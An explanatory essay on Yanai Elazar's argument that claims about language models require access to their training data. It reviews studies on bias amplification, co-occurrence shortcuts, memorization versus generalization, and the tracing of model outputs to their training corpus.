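# Yanai Elazar's argument that claims about language models require access to training data

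## What Elazar claims and what access to training data means

Yanai Elazar is a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University in Israel who studies why generative models, the programs behind chatbots and image generators, behave as they do. After a doctorate at Bar-Ilan, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, and returned to Bar-Ilan as an assistant professor in 2025. He lists his interests as interpretability, data attribution and evaluation, and much of that work returns to the idea that anyone who wants to say what a model has learned should look at its training data. He has never published this idea as a formal argument, so the four premises below are a reconstruction from his papers, slides and posts.

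A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each token, a word or fragment of a word, that could fill a gap in it. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, the model predicts missing or upcoming tokens across an enormous body of text called the pretraining corpus. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions. Post-training then teaches narrower skills, such as following instructions. In *Barely Legal*, Elazar (2025) illustrated the scale for law students: about a hundred thousand words for a book, a hundred million for a person, billions for Wikipedia, and trillions for a large language model. No one, including the people who assembled it, has read a corpus of that size.

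A model has open weights if anyone can download it. It has open data if its developers also publish the training text, so that outsiders can search it and count what it contains, and closed data if they don't. Many models combine open weights with closed data, and journalists tend to call those "open" too.

### An image model that seemed to exaggerate

One of Elazar's own studies shows how training data can change a conclusion about a model, though it concerns images rather than language. When asked for the face of an engineer, the image generator Stable Diffusion draws a woman about one time in ten. Among training images whose captions mention an engineer, the share is about one in four. The model appears to have picked up a stereotype and made it worse, which researchers call bias amplification. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar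 (2023) found this odd, because training pushes a model to fit its data and there is no obvious reason it would exaggerate the bias in them.

They could look into it because Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a public collection of web images with captions. They chose 62 occupations, wrote four prompts that leave gender out, and generated 500 images per occupation and prompt. For the training side they searched the captions for each occupation and sampled 500 matches. A face detector and a classifier then labelled perceived gender (as a binary, a simplification the paper admits), and the team discarded images on which the classifier was less than 90% confident. Their measure was

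A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images. For engineers that gives 40 − 25, or 15 points of amplification. The average over all occupations and prompts came to 12.57 points.

In the training data, 59.5% of the captions state the person's gender. Caption writers mentioned it more often when the person broke the stereotype, as in 68% of the captions for female mechanics and 30% of those for male mechanics. The prompts never mention gender, so the first comparison matched prompts about "engineers" with captions that included many about "female engineers". Among training images of engineers whose captions leave gender out, about 10% show women, the same as in the generated images, and the amplification for that occupation disappears.

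Words also differed in meaning between the captions and the prompts. In LAION captions, "president" can mean the head of a business association or of a basketball club's operations, while the bare prompt mostly produces images of a head of state. To correct for this, the team scored how close each caption was to the prompt in wording and meaning, and kept the 500 closest.

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
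|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that leave gender out | 8.66 |
| Only captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The original captions, reused as the prompts | 0.68 |

The 0.68 figure is a lower bound, since hardly anyone writes prompts that copy training captions, and it rises to 2.05 for captions that leave gender out. The 4.35 figure combines widely different results, including 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". For two of the four prompts, the remaining amplification was statistically distinguishable from zero. Stable Diffusion may well amplify some bias, but about two thirds of the first estimate came from comparing unlike things.

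Anyone can show that the generator draws few female engineers by counting its pictures, but showing that it *amplifies* a bias requires comparing those pictures with the training set. Access to the data did not guarantee a right answer, since the misleading 12.57 came from researchers who had the whole dataset. Some of the relevant training data was also closed, because Stable Diffusion reads its prompts through a component of CLIP, an OpenAI model whose training data is not public. Seshadri and colleagues could not determine how much of the bias came through that component.

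### The argument in four premises

Put in general terms, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A correct output can come from generalization, from memorized text, from contamination or from frequency.
2. These can produce the same output.
3. Which one was at work depends partly on what the training data held.
4. Outsiders cannot establish what the data held without having it.

Suppose a model answers 432 when asked for 24 × 18. It may have learned to multiply, which would be generalization, success on a case that the training data does not answer. It may be repeating a line from a web page word for word, which is verbatim memorization. The question may come from a published test that ended up in the training data, with or without its answer key, which is contamination. Or 432 may appear near 24 and 18 more often than other numbers do. Researchers measure that with a co-occurrence count,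 the number of times two terms appear together in a sentence, document or training sequence.

The four explanations overlap somewhat. Contamination means that test questions appear in the training corpus, and it raises scores largely because the model memorizes them. The four can still be treated as rival explanations for a good score.

The second premise is stronger for a single answer than for a hundred. A model that has only memorized 24 × 18 will probably get 24 × 19 wrong, and an outsider can test that without the corpus. The third premise is more useful for ruling out copying than for proving it. If a sentence appears nowhere in the training text, the model cannot have copied it from there. But if a search finds the sentence, the model may have copied it or may still have worked the answer out. Researchers usually search for matching n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words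 or tokens.

Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise. Membership inference estimates from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data, and *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* presents a method for identifying training data of OpenAI's GPT-4 without access to its weights or token probabilities. If such methods work well enough, outsiders can sometimes learn what the data contained without access to it. The distinction between outsiders and the company matters too, because a company can search its own corpus and announce the result, but everyone else then has to take its word for it.

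Elazar's claim can be read in two ways. The strong reading is that without access to the training data, nobody outside the company can tell whether an answer reflects generalization. The weak reading is that claims made without access are less certain than claims made with it, which is hard to deny. The strong reading would invalidate a good deal of published work on commercial models, so it needs more support than the few slides offered for it.

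### What Elazar has said, and how strongly

In slides for a talk at Georgetown University in April 2023, *My Intended Dissertation, It's (Retrospective) Disruption, And My Current Research*, Elazar (2023) states the strong reading outright. He ends with a list under the words "We can't claim". It rules out claims of "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear only once models grow large, without an understanding of the data. It also rules out claims of generalization without decontamination, of bias amplification without measuring bias in the data, and of memorization without checking that the text was in the data. Bias amplification and memorization are by definition relations between a model and its data, so his position on them is well supported. Emergent abilities are a harder case, because a sudden jump in test scores is visible without the corpus, even if its cause isn't.

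A year earlier, Elazar and eight co-authors made a narrower statement in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner et al., 2022). They wrote that the validity of their analysis "depends on having access to the training data of the inspected models". Their method counts how often names occur together in the training text, so it needs that text. The statement supports the strong reading only for that analysis. In the same passage, they urge developers to release their data.

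The 2024 talks take a similar but weaker position. At IBM in May, Elazar (2024), in *What's In My Big Data?*, argued that training makes a model fit its data as closely as it can, so the model roughly mirrors the data, and "we need to understand the data" to learn what models can and can't do. This is a claim about understanding models in general, and it doesn't quite say that every particular claim about them fails without the corpus. The argument also skips a step, since a model can fit its data by storing passages or by finding rules that produce them, and the fit alone doesn't show which. Two months earlier, after presenting the image study at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, Elazar (2024), in *The Simpson and Bias Amplification Paradoxes*, had called understanding the data "crucial", which is consistent with both the general claim and the stronger one.

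Some of Elazar's statements from 2025 fit only the weak reading. In *Understanding Generative Models Inside Out*, a talk abstract from February, Elazar (2025) put scrutiny of training data alongside two other approaches, uncovering the concepts inside a model and evaluating how it learns. In April, posting about a paper he had written with Jack Merullo and others, he was excited that measurements of a model's internals can "reveal information about the training data, even without having access to it". That statement counts against the strong reading.

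By contrast, in his abstract for an August 2025 talk at *The First Workshop on Large Language Model Memorization*, Elazar argued that verbatim copying is rare and that models more often absorb whole distributions, such as the colour palette of a film-maker or the gender ratios in a set of captions. This is called distributional memorization, the degree to which a model's output probabilities follow frequencies in its training data. Measuring it directly requires counts across a corpus, and therefore more access than searching for one copied sentence.

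Elazar does not appear to have retreated from his argument between 2023 and 2025. In July 2025 he was still urging academics to embrace open data despite its drawbacks. The apparent change may reflect the format, since a closing slide listing what "I can't claim" is a different kind of writing from an abstract for a general seminar.

Some of the better-known statements on this subject come from other people at Ai2. In the newsletter that announced one of Elazar's projects (Ai2, 2023), Ali Farhadi, the institute's chief executive, said "We're pushing for a glass box". The same issue quotes, without naming the speaker, a remark that datasets are among the most important components of language models. Sophie Lebrecht, also of Ai2, made a similar case to The Stack for publishing training data (*AI2's Sophie Lebrecht*). These remarks show what the institute thought while Elazar worked there, but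 they aren't evidence of how strong a claim he would make himself.

### From weights to the order of the text

"Access" can mean several things. With the weights alone, a researcher can run any prompt, read off the exact probabilities and examine the model's internals, but can only infer what it trained on. A description of the data adds the names of the sources, which is of limited help. Facebook's developers had described the corpus for their language model RoBERTa, but the original text was not public, so for the 2022 study Elazar and colleagues trained their own version on Wikipedia and a collection of books, for 83 passes over the data. Their results hold for the model they built, and it is only a reasonable guess that Facebook's own RoBERTa behaves the same way.

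With the full text, researchers can check for a particular sentence or count occurrences of a pair of names. But a corpus of trillions of tokens is nearly useless to them without an index that answers queries quickly. The image study depended on an index that Elazar and colleagues had built for their What's In My Big Data? project. OLMoTrace, a later tool that Elazar co-authored in 2025, finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data within seconds.

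Fuller access also includes the order in which the model saw the text. If researchers know the step at which a fact first appeared, and have copies of the model saved before and after it, they can check whether the model learned the fact. Ai2's *Studying how models learn* bases its case for openness on this kind of experiment, which requires researchers to "know exactly what the model is seeing and when".

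Ai2's releases provide most of these levels at once. Elazar is a co-author of both Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens, and OLMo, Ai2's family of language models trained on it. When the first models came out in February 2024, Axios reported in *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* that the seven-billion-parameter version came with its full training data and pretraining code, more than most companies had released with their "open" models. The institute said this would help researchers better understand how such systems work. Dirk Groeneveld, an engineer on the project, likewise described OLMo and Dolma as tools for studying the science behind text-generating AI, according to OODA Loop's *AI2 open sources text-generating AI models*.

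In March 2025, Ai2 released OLMo 2 32B and described it as the first fully open model to beat OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI was already selling stronger models by then, so the models that outsiders could fully inspect were not the most capable ones. Ai2 released Olmo 3 that November.

Copyright is one obstacle to more releases of this kind, because developers usually train on text they have no licence to republish. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), from a collaboration that includes the research group EleutherAI, Ai2 and several universities, tries to avoid this problem by collecting eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. According to the paper, earlier collections of such text were too small or too poor in quality to produce a capable model.

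## How often facts appear in the training data

A language model can often give the right answer by following how frequently words appear in its training text. For example, larger countries tend to be mentioned more often in OLMo 2's training corpus, with a correlation of 0.62 between area and mentions on logarithmic scales. A model that always named the more-mentioned country would do well when asked which of two countries is larger. But it would get France and Brazil wrong, because France has 211.5 million mentions to Brazil's 67.3 million, and Brazil is about fifteen times the size. The example comes from *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), of which Elazar is a senior author.

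The most frequent answer in the training data is often also the true one, so a model could score well on a geography quiz because it has learned geography or because it has only learned word counts. Statisticians call this confounding, where two possible causes occur together and the outcome can't be attributed to either one.

Frequency also correlates with success on harder material. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 scholarly references. Across 16 of the models, from four families, model size and how well the training data covered the topic together explained 60% of the variation in recall. This correlation doesn't show what the models do with the frequencies.

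### The 2022 study

In 2022, Elazar and colleagues tried to go beyond correlation and establish causation. Their running example was the prompt "Barack Obama was born in …". The right answer is Honolulu, but in their illustration the place that appears most often alongside Obama's name is Chicago. A model that outputs Chicago may be ignoring the word "born". They tested 32 models, mostly versions of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words. The method has held up better than the numbers, which are mainly of historical interest because the models are tiny by today's standards.

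They proposed three shortcuts that a model might use:

- Exact match: the training text contains the sentence "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu", and the model reproduces its last word.
- Pattern-object co-occurrence: the model outputs the place that most often appears with "was born in", whoever the sentence is about.
- Subject-object co-occurrence: the model outputs the place that most often shares a sentence with "Barack Obama", whatever the prompt asks about him.

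Each shortcut leads to a different mistake. A model that relies on exact match will probably fail when someone rephrases the sentence. A model that relies on pattern-object co-occurrence gives everyone the same birthplace, and one that relies on subject-object co-occurrence gives the same city for where Obama was born, where he married and where he worked.

The direct test would be to change the counts in the corpus, train a new model and see whether its answers change. The team considered this impractical and estimated the effect from existing models instead. They began with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. Facts about the world influence which names appear together. Facts, counts and phrasing produce the sentences that make up the dataset, and the dataset shapes the model. The model and the prompt produce the prediction. The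 team drew the graph themselves over several rounds of discussion, and every missing arrow is an assumption that no direct influence exists.

Such a graph shows which variables have to stay fixed in a fair comparison. The calculation then uses the backdoor formula, a standard tool of causal inference:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

For subject-object co-occurrence, X is whether a place is the one that appears most often with the subject, and Y is whether the model outputs that place. The "do" means setting X by intervention rather than observing it. Z stands for the confounders, here the co-occurrence count, sorted into five bins from "at most one" to "over a thousand". The formula compares cases within each bin and averages the results, weighting each bin by how common it is.

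The team used matching to make the comparisons closer still. For each subject, they paired the two terms that appear with it most often and kept the wording the same. Apple's browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. The model completed "Safari is a product of …" with Apple, which counts as a hit for Apple and a miss for Google. For exact match, they paired two wordings of the same fact. The corpus contains "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" but not a rephrased version, and the model filled in Alberta both times, so that pair adds nothing to the effect.

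Apple is both the most frequent answer and the correct one, so the Safari prompt alone can't show whether the model relies on a shortcut. The team therefore wrote 194 *anti-patterns*, sentences that call for the same type of answer but ask about something else. For "Safari was sold to …" the model output Boeing, an odd answer but not the company that appears most often with Safari. For "Paris is not the capital of …" it output France.

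The final measure is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)]

This is the average outcome with the supposed cause present, minus the average outcome without it. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its positive results only make sense this way round.) Multiplied by 100, the effects are in percentage points:

| Model | Exact match | Pattern-object | Subject-object |
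|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| MultiBERTs (average of 25 BERT models) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT-base | 5.38 | 3.10 | 14.51 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

Each of these figures is a difference between two rates. BERT-base's 18.54 means that, after the adjustments, the model output the subject's most frequent companion 18.54 percentage points more often than the runner-up. Rates of 30% and 11.46% would produce that figure, and so would 20% and 1.46%. The paper describes it as the share of BERT's predictions that are *based on* the most frequent companion, but the difference alone can't show that.

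The controls suggest that the effect of subject-object co-occurrence is real. A simulated model that always followed the shortcut scored 100, and one that always gave the correct answer scored 0.23. Models with random weights scored within half a point of zero. The pattern-object results are noisier. Untrained models scored from −3.52 to 3.58, so ALBERT-base's 3.10 may be due to chance.

The averages also hide large differences between kinds of fact. For the MultiBERTs, the subject-object effect was 57.64 points for capitals and 1.93 for places of birth. The paper's opening example, Obama's place of birth, therefore belongs to a relation where this shortcut had almost no measured effect. The authors suggest that when the effect is weak, a model may never have retained the facts, may use some other shortcut, or may actually have generalized.

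RoBERTa's figures come from a replacement the team trained because the original's training text wasn't public. In this model, the two co-occurrence effects were in the reverse order from BERT's. The team suspects this is because BERT is also trained to judge whether one sentence follows another, while RoBERTa isn't. Retraining also gave the team a saved copy of the model after every pass over the data. The exact-match effect stayed around zero for about 30 passes and then climbed to 5.39, which fits the idea that repetition encourages verbatim memorization.

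Relying on frequency is sometimes reasonable. If a model's training data never mentioned where Enrico Fermi was born, the model could sensibly guess Rome from his Italian name. But the facts in this study came from a database built on Wikipedia, which the models had trained on, so the authors took the effects as a sign of poor generalization.

The estimates are biased if some variable missing from the causal graph affects both the counts and the predictions, and the authors concede that no test can rule this out. They call unobserved confounding "the Achilles heel of most non-experimental studies" and include their own. They left a sensitivity analysis for later, which would estimate how much a hidden confounder could distort the result. One possible confounder is how a fact is worded. A pair like Paris and France probably appears in plainer and more varied statements of the fact than a rare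 pair does, and the graph has no variable for that.

### Changing the data and training again

Researchers usually address a hidden confounder by running an experiment. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) found a way to do this without training a model from scratch. They used OLMo 2, whose developers publish saved copies of the model (checkpoints) along with the training text in its original order. The researchers pick facts that the model learned between two checkpoints and replace the relevant documents in that stretch of text. They resume training from the earlier checkpoint and compare the new model with the original. Each run covers only 150 or 500 training steps, and apart from the replaced documents, the model gets the same text in the same order.

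They first replaced documents that contained both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". These made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch of training. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. Accuracy on the targeted facts dropped, but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer for each relation. If the pairings in that stretch fully explained the models' accuracy, it should have fallen to the baseline. It did so only when the team replaced every document that mentioned *either* name, which was 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. When they instead moved documents with the right pairings to an earlier point in training, the models learned many of the facts sooner, but not all of them.

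Another case concerned gender bias. Each test sentence mentions two professions and a pronoun, as in "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and the task is to identify whom the pronoun refers to. The models did better when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. Swapping the pronouns in training documents that mention those professions reduced the gap in both models, which had one billion and seven billion parameters.

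Multiple-choice questions were harder to match to documents, because many contain no obvious pair of names to search for. The team instead ranked documents with search tools and replaced the top thousand for each question. With a keyword search, the smaller model's accuracy on the targeted questions from SciQ, a science test, fell from 89.8% to 48.3%, against 25% for the baseline. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, it fell only from 89.8% to 76%. Accuracy fell less when the team searched by similarity of meaning.

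These interventions are much better evidence of cause than the 2022 estimates, at least for the early training steps they cover. They are weaker evidence about the finished model, and the model may have learned some of the same facts from text before the edited stretch. The searches were also crude. GPT-5 judged that 9.8% to 61.3% of the sampled matching documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method, and its agreement with a human annotator was only moderate.

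It is also hard to tell whether models learn facts or just pairings, because a document that mentions both Paris and France may also state that Paris is the capital. Removing the document removes both the statement and the co-occurrence. Nadkarni and colleagues show that such documents help cause the learning, but not that the model was following co-occurrence counts, which is the question the anti-patterns addressed.

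The country-size study comes closer, because Chan and colleagues changed frequency itself. They trained small models (163 million parameters) on ordinary text mixed with a few solved comparisons, and tracked which strategy best predicted the models' answers. Early on, the models tended to choose the country with more mentions, then whichever was named in a particular position in the question, and finally the correct one. When the researchers evened out how often the training text mentioned each country, the early tendency to choose the one with more mentions became much weaker and the models learned the correct comparison sooner.

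They found the same order in OLMo 2. At the earliest checkpoint of its largest version, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 comparison tasks, including most of those that asked for the smaller item, where the frequent answer is usually wrong. On country areas, the versions with 13 and 32 billion parameters later learned the comparison, while those with one and seven billion kept favouring a position. Frequency therefore seems to be a shortcut that larger models can mostly stop using, at least on this kind of task. They didn't retrain the large models on altered data, so they can't show that frequency caused the early phase at that scale. Even in the small models, evening out the mentions meant dropping some passages and adding others, which also changed the mix of topics.

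Frequency can also be a poor predictor of a finished model's performance. *MemoReason* (2026) tested a reasoning version of Olmo 3 on questions about 100 documents, once with the real names and once with invented ones. If familiarity helps, replacing famous names should hurt performance more than replacing obscure ones. The correlation between the names' frequency and the drop in performance was −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The analysis averages the counts of all the replaced names in a document, so it could easily miss a smaller effect, but the result casts doubt on the assumption that frequent names explain good performance.

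### Estimating the counts from the model

Most of these experiments needed the corpus, which fits Elazar's premise that outsiders can't establish what the training data contained without access to it. One of his own papers weakens that premise. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model's internals reflect how often terms appeared in its training data.

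Inside a model, a name such as "Miles Davis" becomes a long list of numbers. To complete "Miles Davis plays the …", the model passes these numbers through many layers of complicated calculation and ends up with another list, which yields "trumpet". For some relations, a much simpler calculation gives nearly the same result:

o ≈ Ws + b

Here s is the list for the subject, o is the list that produces the answer, W is a fixed table of numbers and b is a fixed list. A linear relational embedding is a single W and b used for a whole relation. The researchers estimate it from eight examples and check whether it also works for other musicians and instruments. In one check, called causality, they use the embedding to edit the numbers for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar", and count how often such edits succeed.

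Across 24 kinds of fact, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together in the training sequences. Its correlations with the frequency of the subject alone and the object alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. In the seven-billion-parameter OLMo, causality was typically above 0.9 for a kind of fact once its subject-object pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 4,000 for the one-billion-parameter OLMo and about 2,000 for GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on a public corpus called the Pile. In the OLMo models, the stage of training at which the pairs appeared didn't matter.

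Three models are too few to establish a general threshold, and the team didn't retrain them to test for causation. A model can also answer correctly without a good linear representation or a high count. Given five examples in the prompt, the larger OLMo named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, even though its causality score for that relation was 44% and the average star and constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times.

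Merullo and colleagues then trained a regression model on OLMo to estimate a term's frequency from measurements of these linear representations, and applied it to GPT-J as though GPT-J's training data were closed. That data, the Pile, is public, so they could check the estimates. For the objects of a relation, such as "The Beatles" in a prompt about John Lennon's band, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. The figure was 42% for a regression that used only the model's answer probabilities and accuracy, and 31% for guessing the average frequency. When they trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, the new method's figure was only 49%, compared with 41% for both alternatives.

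A factor of ten is a generous margin, and some estimates missed by far more. The regression came close for Australia, estimating about 3 million mentions when the true count was 3.6 million. But it estimated 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes, when the true count was 2,817. For Princess Diana, whom the corpus mentions 27,094 times, it estimated 5,826 mentions when the prompt was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

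This is still evidence against the strong reading of Elazar's claim, since the method recovers something about a corpus that the researchers treated as closed. But the method needs open weights, because nobody can measure these representations through a chat interface. It also needs at least one model with open data to calibrate the regression, and the total number of training tokens for both models to scale the estimates. The authors don't guarantee that it works on models they didn't test.

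The method is weakest at estimating how often a subject and an object appear *together*, which is the count that matters most here. These estimates were at best modestly better than guessing the average, and on OLMo they were about the same. The 2022 study depended on knowing that Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google, and an estimate that may be off by a factor of ten can't show which count is higher.

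## Telling memorization from generalization

Even exact counts would show only what the training text contained, not how a model used it. Elazar's August 2025 talk on distributional memorization at the L2M2 workshop covered the practical problems of studying that use. Researchers have to choose which concepts to count, such as the recurring grammar of newswire prose, and how to measure them.

### Comparing a model with its corpus

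In *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024), Wang, Antoniades, Elazar and colleagues proposed a way to measure distributional memorization on ordinary test questions. The method starts with a *task-gram table*, a list of n-gram pairs, each with one n-gram from a question and one from its correct answer. A separate model checks that the two are close in meaning. For translation into Spanish, "results of the vote" pairs with "resultados de la votación".

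The team then searched the training corpus for these pairs with the What's In My Big Data? index and turned the counts into a probability:

P(a | q) = C(q, a) / C(q)

Here q is the n-gram from the question and a is the one from the answer. C(q, a) is the number of times they appear in the same document, and C(q) is the number of times q appears at all. The team also recorded the probability that the language model gives to a after reading the question and the correct answer up to that point. Distributional memorization is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of probabilities, which compares their rankings and ignores the exact values. Without ties, the formula is

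ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1))

where k is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks.

In an invented example, three pairs have corpus probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. If the model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the order is the same, so every rank difference d is zero and the correlation is 1. If it gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the order is reversed, so the squared rank differences add up to 8 and the correlation is −1.

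A score of 1 or −1 does not by itself show whether the model copied or reasoned. A model that had properly learned the facts might still score 1 because it was most confident about the ones people write about most, while one that had stored a single rare document word for word might score −1 because it was most confident about the rarest pair.

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, and in some tests to OLMo. The correlations in the first two rows are for three-word n-grams.

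| Test | Correlation with the corpus | As models get larger |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | Above 0.35 | Correlation rises |
| MMLU, knowledge subjects | Above 0.25 | Correlation falls |
| MMLU, reasoning subjects | Weaker for three-word n-grams | Correlation falls |
| WMT-09 (translation) | Not significant | More new n-gram pairs |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | Not significant | Rankings disagree more |

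"Generalization v.s. Memorization" concludes that memorization matters more for simple factual questions and generalization matters more for harder reasoning. The evidence for the claim about reasoning is weak. The paper defines distributional generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model's generalization score rises whenever its memorization score falls, even if its answers are wrong. A model that assigned probabilities at random would show almost no correlation with the training data, and so would appear to generalize very well.

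The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the team instead measured how closely the models' written working resembled the reference solutions. Even an OLMo model with extra training in following instructions solved only 7.9%. These models' probabilities on maths problems don't follow the corpus counts, but the models fail nearly every problem, so we can't learn from them how successful reasoning works.

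Wang and colleagues take the falling correlation on MMLU as a sign that recalling rare knowledge requires generalization. But a larger model may just be better at remembering facts it has seen only a few times, which most people would call memorization. Its confidence would then depend less on frequency, so the correlation would fall.

Translation provides better evidence of generalization. The larger models translated better and also produced more n-gram pairs that never appear together in a training document. But a mistranslation can also produce new pairs. In one of the paper's examples, a small Pythia model mistranslated a sentence about American politicians rejecting a plan to stabilize the financial sector, and its output mentioned a "Regional Development Commission for Social Security."

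Two more experiments support the conclusion about factual questions. The first estimated whether training on a given document would have improved the answer to a given test question. This influence was greatest for TriviaQA and smallest for translation, though the team sampled only 50 documents per question and left out GSM8K. In the second, GPT-4o rewrote the instructions in wording that was either more or less common in the corpus. The common wording raised OLMo's TriviaQA score from 29.8% to 36.4%. The uncommon wording helped on GSM8K, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points, and 0.1 points is about one question on a test of roughly a thousand.

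A later study, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), also complicates the TriviaQA result. It tracked distributional memorization in Pythia models through pretraining, using a version of the measure based on the longest matching run of text. Memorization peaked partway through and then levelled off or fell slightly, while most of the improvement in TriviaQA accuracy came later. In 72% of cases the matching run was four tokens or shorter, so this version mostly captures short phrases and could miss the longer-range pairings that Wang and colleagues counted. The result still suggests that a model can get better at trivia without following the corpus more closely.

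### Larger models and longer copies

Elazar's work also contains an apparent contradiction about model size. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) found that text from larger models is less novel. They measured novelty as the share of a text's n-grams that appear nowhere in the training corpus. In their example, each letter is a token, the corpus contains only "hello" and "world", and a model writes "lloyd". One of the five letters is new (y), as are two of the four two-letter strings (oy and yd) and two of the three three-letter strings.

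The team had eight Pythia models each write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens, then searched the whole Pile for every string in them. People reuse phrases too, so the comparison needed human text that the models had not trained on. A quarter of the documents in the Pile's held-out portion shared a run of 50 tokens with the training portion, so the team instead used Reddit posts and scientific papers from after the Pile's cutoff date.

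Of the two-token strings from the largest model, 8% were new, compared with 5% in the human text. For strings of ten tokens the figures were 93% and 98%, and for strings of 100 tokens they were 99% and 100%. The model repeated long strings more often than people did, but the great majority of its long strings were new. Much of what it copied was boilerplate, including a 64-token piece of a software licence that appears about 45,000 times in the Pile. The share of ten-token strings that were new fell to 69% when the model always chose the most probable next token.

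To compare model sizes, the team found the longest sequence ending at each token that also appeared in the training data, then averaged the lengths. The average was 4.18 tokens for the smallest model, 6.19 for the largest, and 4.74 for the human text.

Wang and colleagues noticed that Merrill's result conflicted with their own on translation. They suggested that Merrill's team had prompted the models with text resembling the training data, which might encourage memorization, while translation was less familiar. This explanation doesn't fit well, because the models in the size comparison wrote without any prompt. The results more likely differ because the two studies measured different things. Merrill and colleagues measured the *share* of unbroken strings that were new, while Wang and colleagues reported the *number* of new pairs linking a source sentence to its translation. A better translator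 may produce more pairs of every kind, including new ones. Both findings can be true, and neither supports a general rule that larger models memorize more or less.

### Familiar grammar in new sentences

A search for exact strings misses text that keeps the structure of a training example but changes the words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, looked for such text by replacing every word with its part of speech. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" becomes article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. They call a sequence that recurs often enough within a collection of texts a *syntactic template*.

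When models summarized film reviews, an average of 95% of outputs contained a template six words long, compared with 38% of the human-written texts. The team then looked for templates from OLMo's output among the 50,000 most common sequences of that length in a ten-billion-token sample of its pretraining corpus. They found 75% of the templates there, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences that weren't templates. The abstract gives these figures as 76% and 35%, and describes the second as human-written text. OLMo had learned the templates by its first saved checkpoint, after four billion tokens, so they don't come from post-training.

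These figures concern style more than copying, since anyone who writes ordinary English uses common grammatical sequences. In a stricter test, the researchers gave OLMo the start of a passage that appears many times in the corpus. OLMo continued with the exact words 5.3% of the time and with the exact sequence of parts of speech 6.4% of the time. The second figure includes the word-for-word copies, so counting matches in parts of speech added about one percentage point. One of the extra cases was a property listing that OLMo repeated with different rents.

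Templates are also easy to count in the output of models with closed training data, and 98.2% of GPT-4o's film summaries contained at least one. "Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text" suggests that templates may hint at what such models trained on. But only OLMo's templates could be traced to a training corpus, so applying this suggestion to GPT-4o means extrapolating from another developer's model.

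### What a matching passage proves

The most direct way to check a single answer is to search the training data for its wording. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The tool finds the longest stretches of a response that appear verbatim in the data, keeps the most distinctive ones, and displays up to ten documents for each.

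In one example, OLMo correctly solved a combinatorics problem from the AIME, an American maths competition. OLMoTrace found one line of the model's working, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, in the post-training data. The model may have memorized that line. But the calculation is correct, and anyone who did it in standard notation would write much the same thing.

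Liu and colleagues warn that the documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output. The model could have learned the same thing from other documents, or from many documents together. Establishing a cause requires an intervention, such as replacing documents and resuming training, as Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues did.

Finding no match is also inconclusive, except as evidence against word-for-word copying. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables, where each new name interrupts the match. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

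### Answers that no one had written

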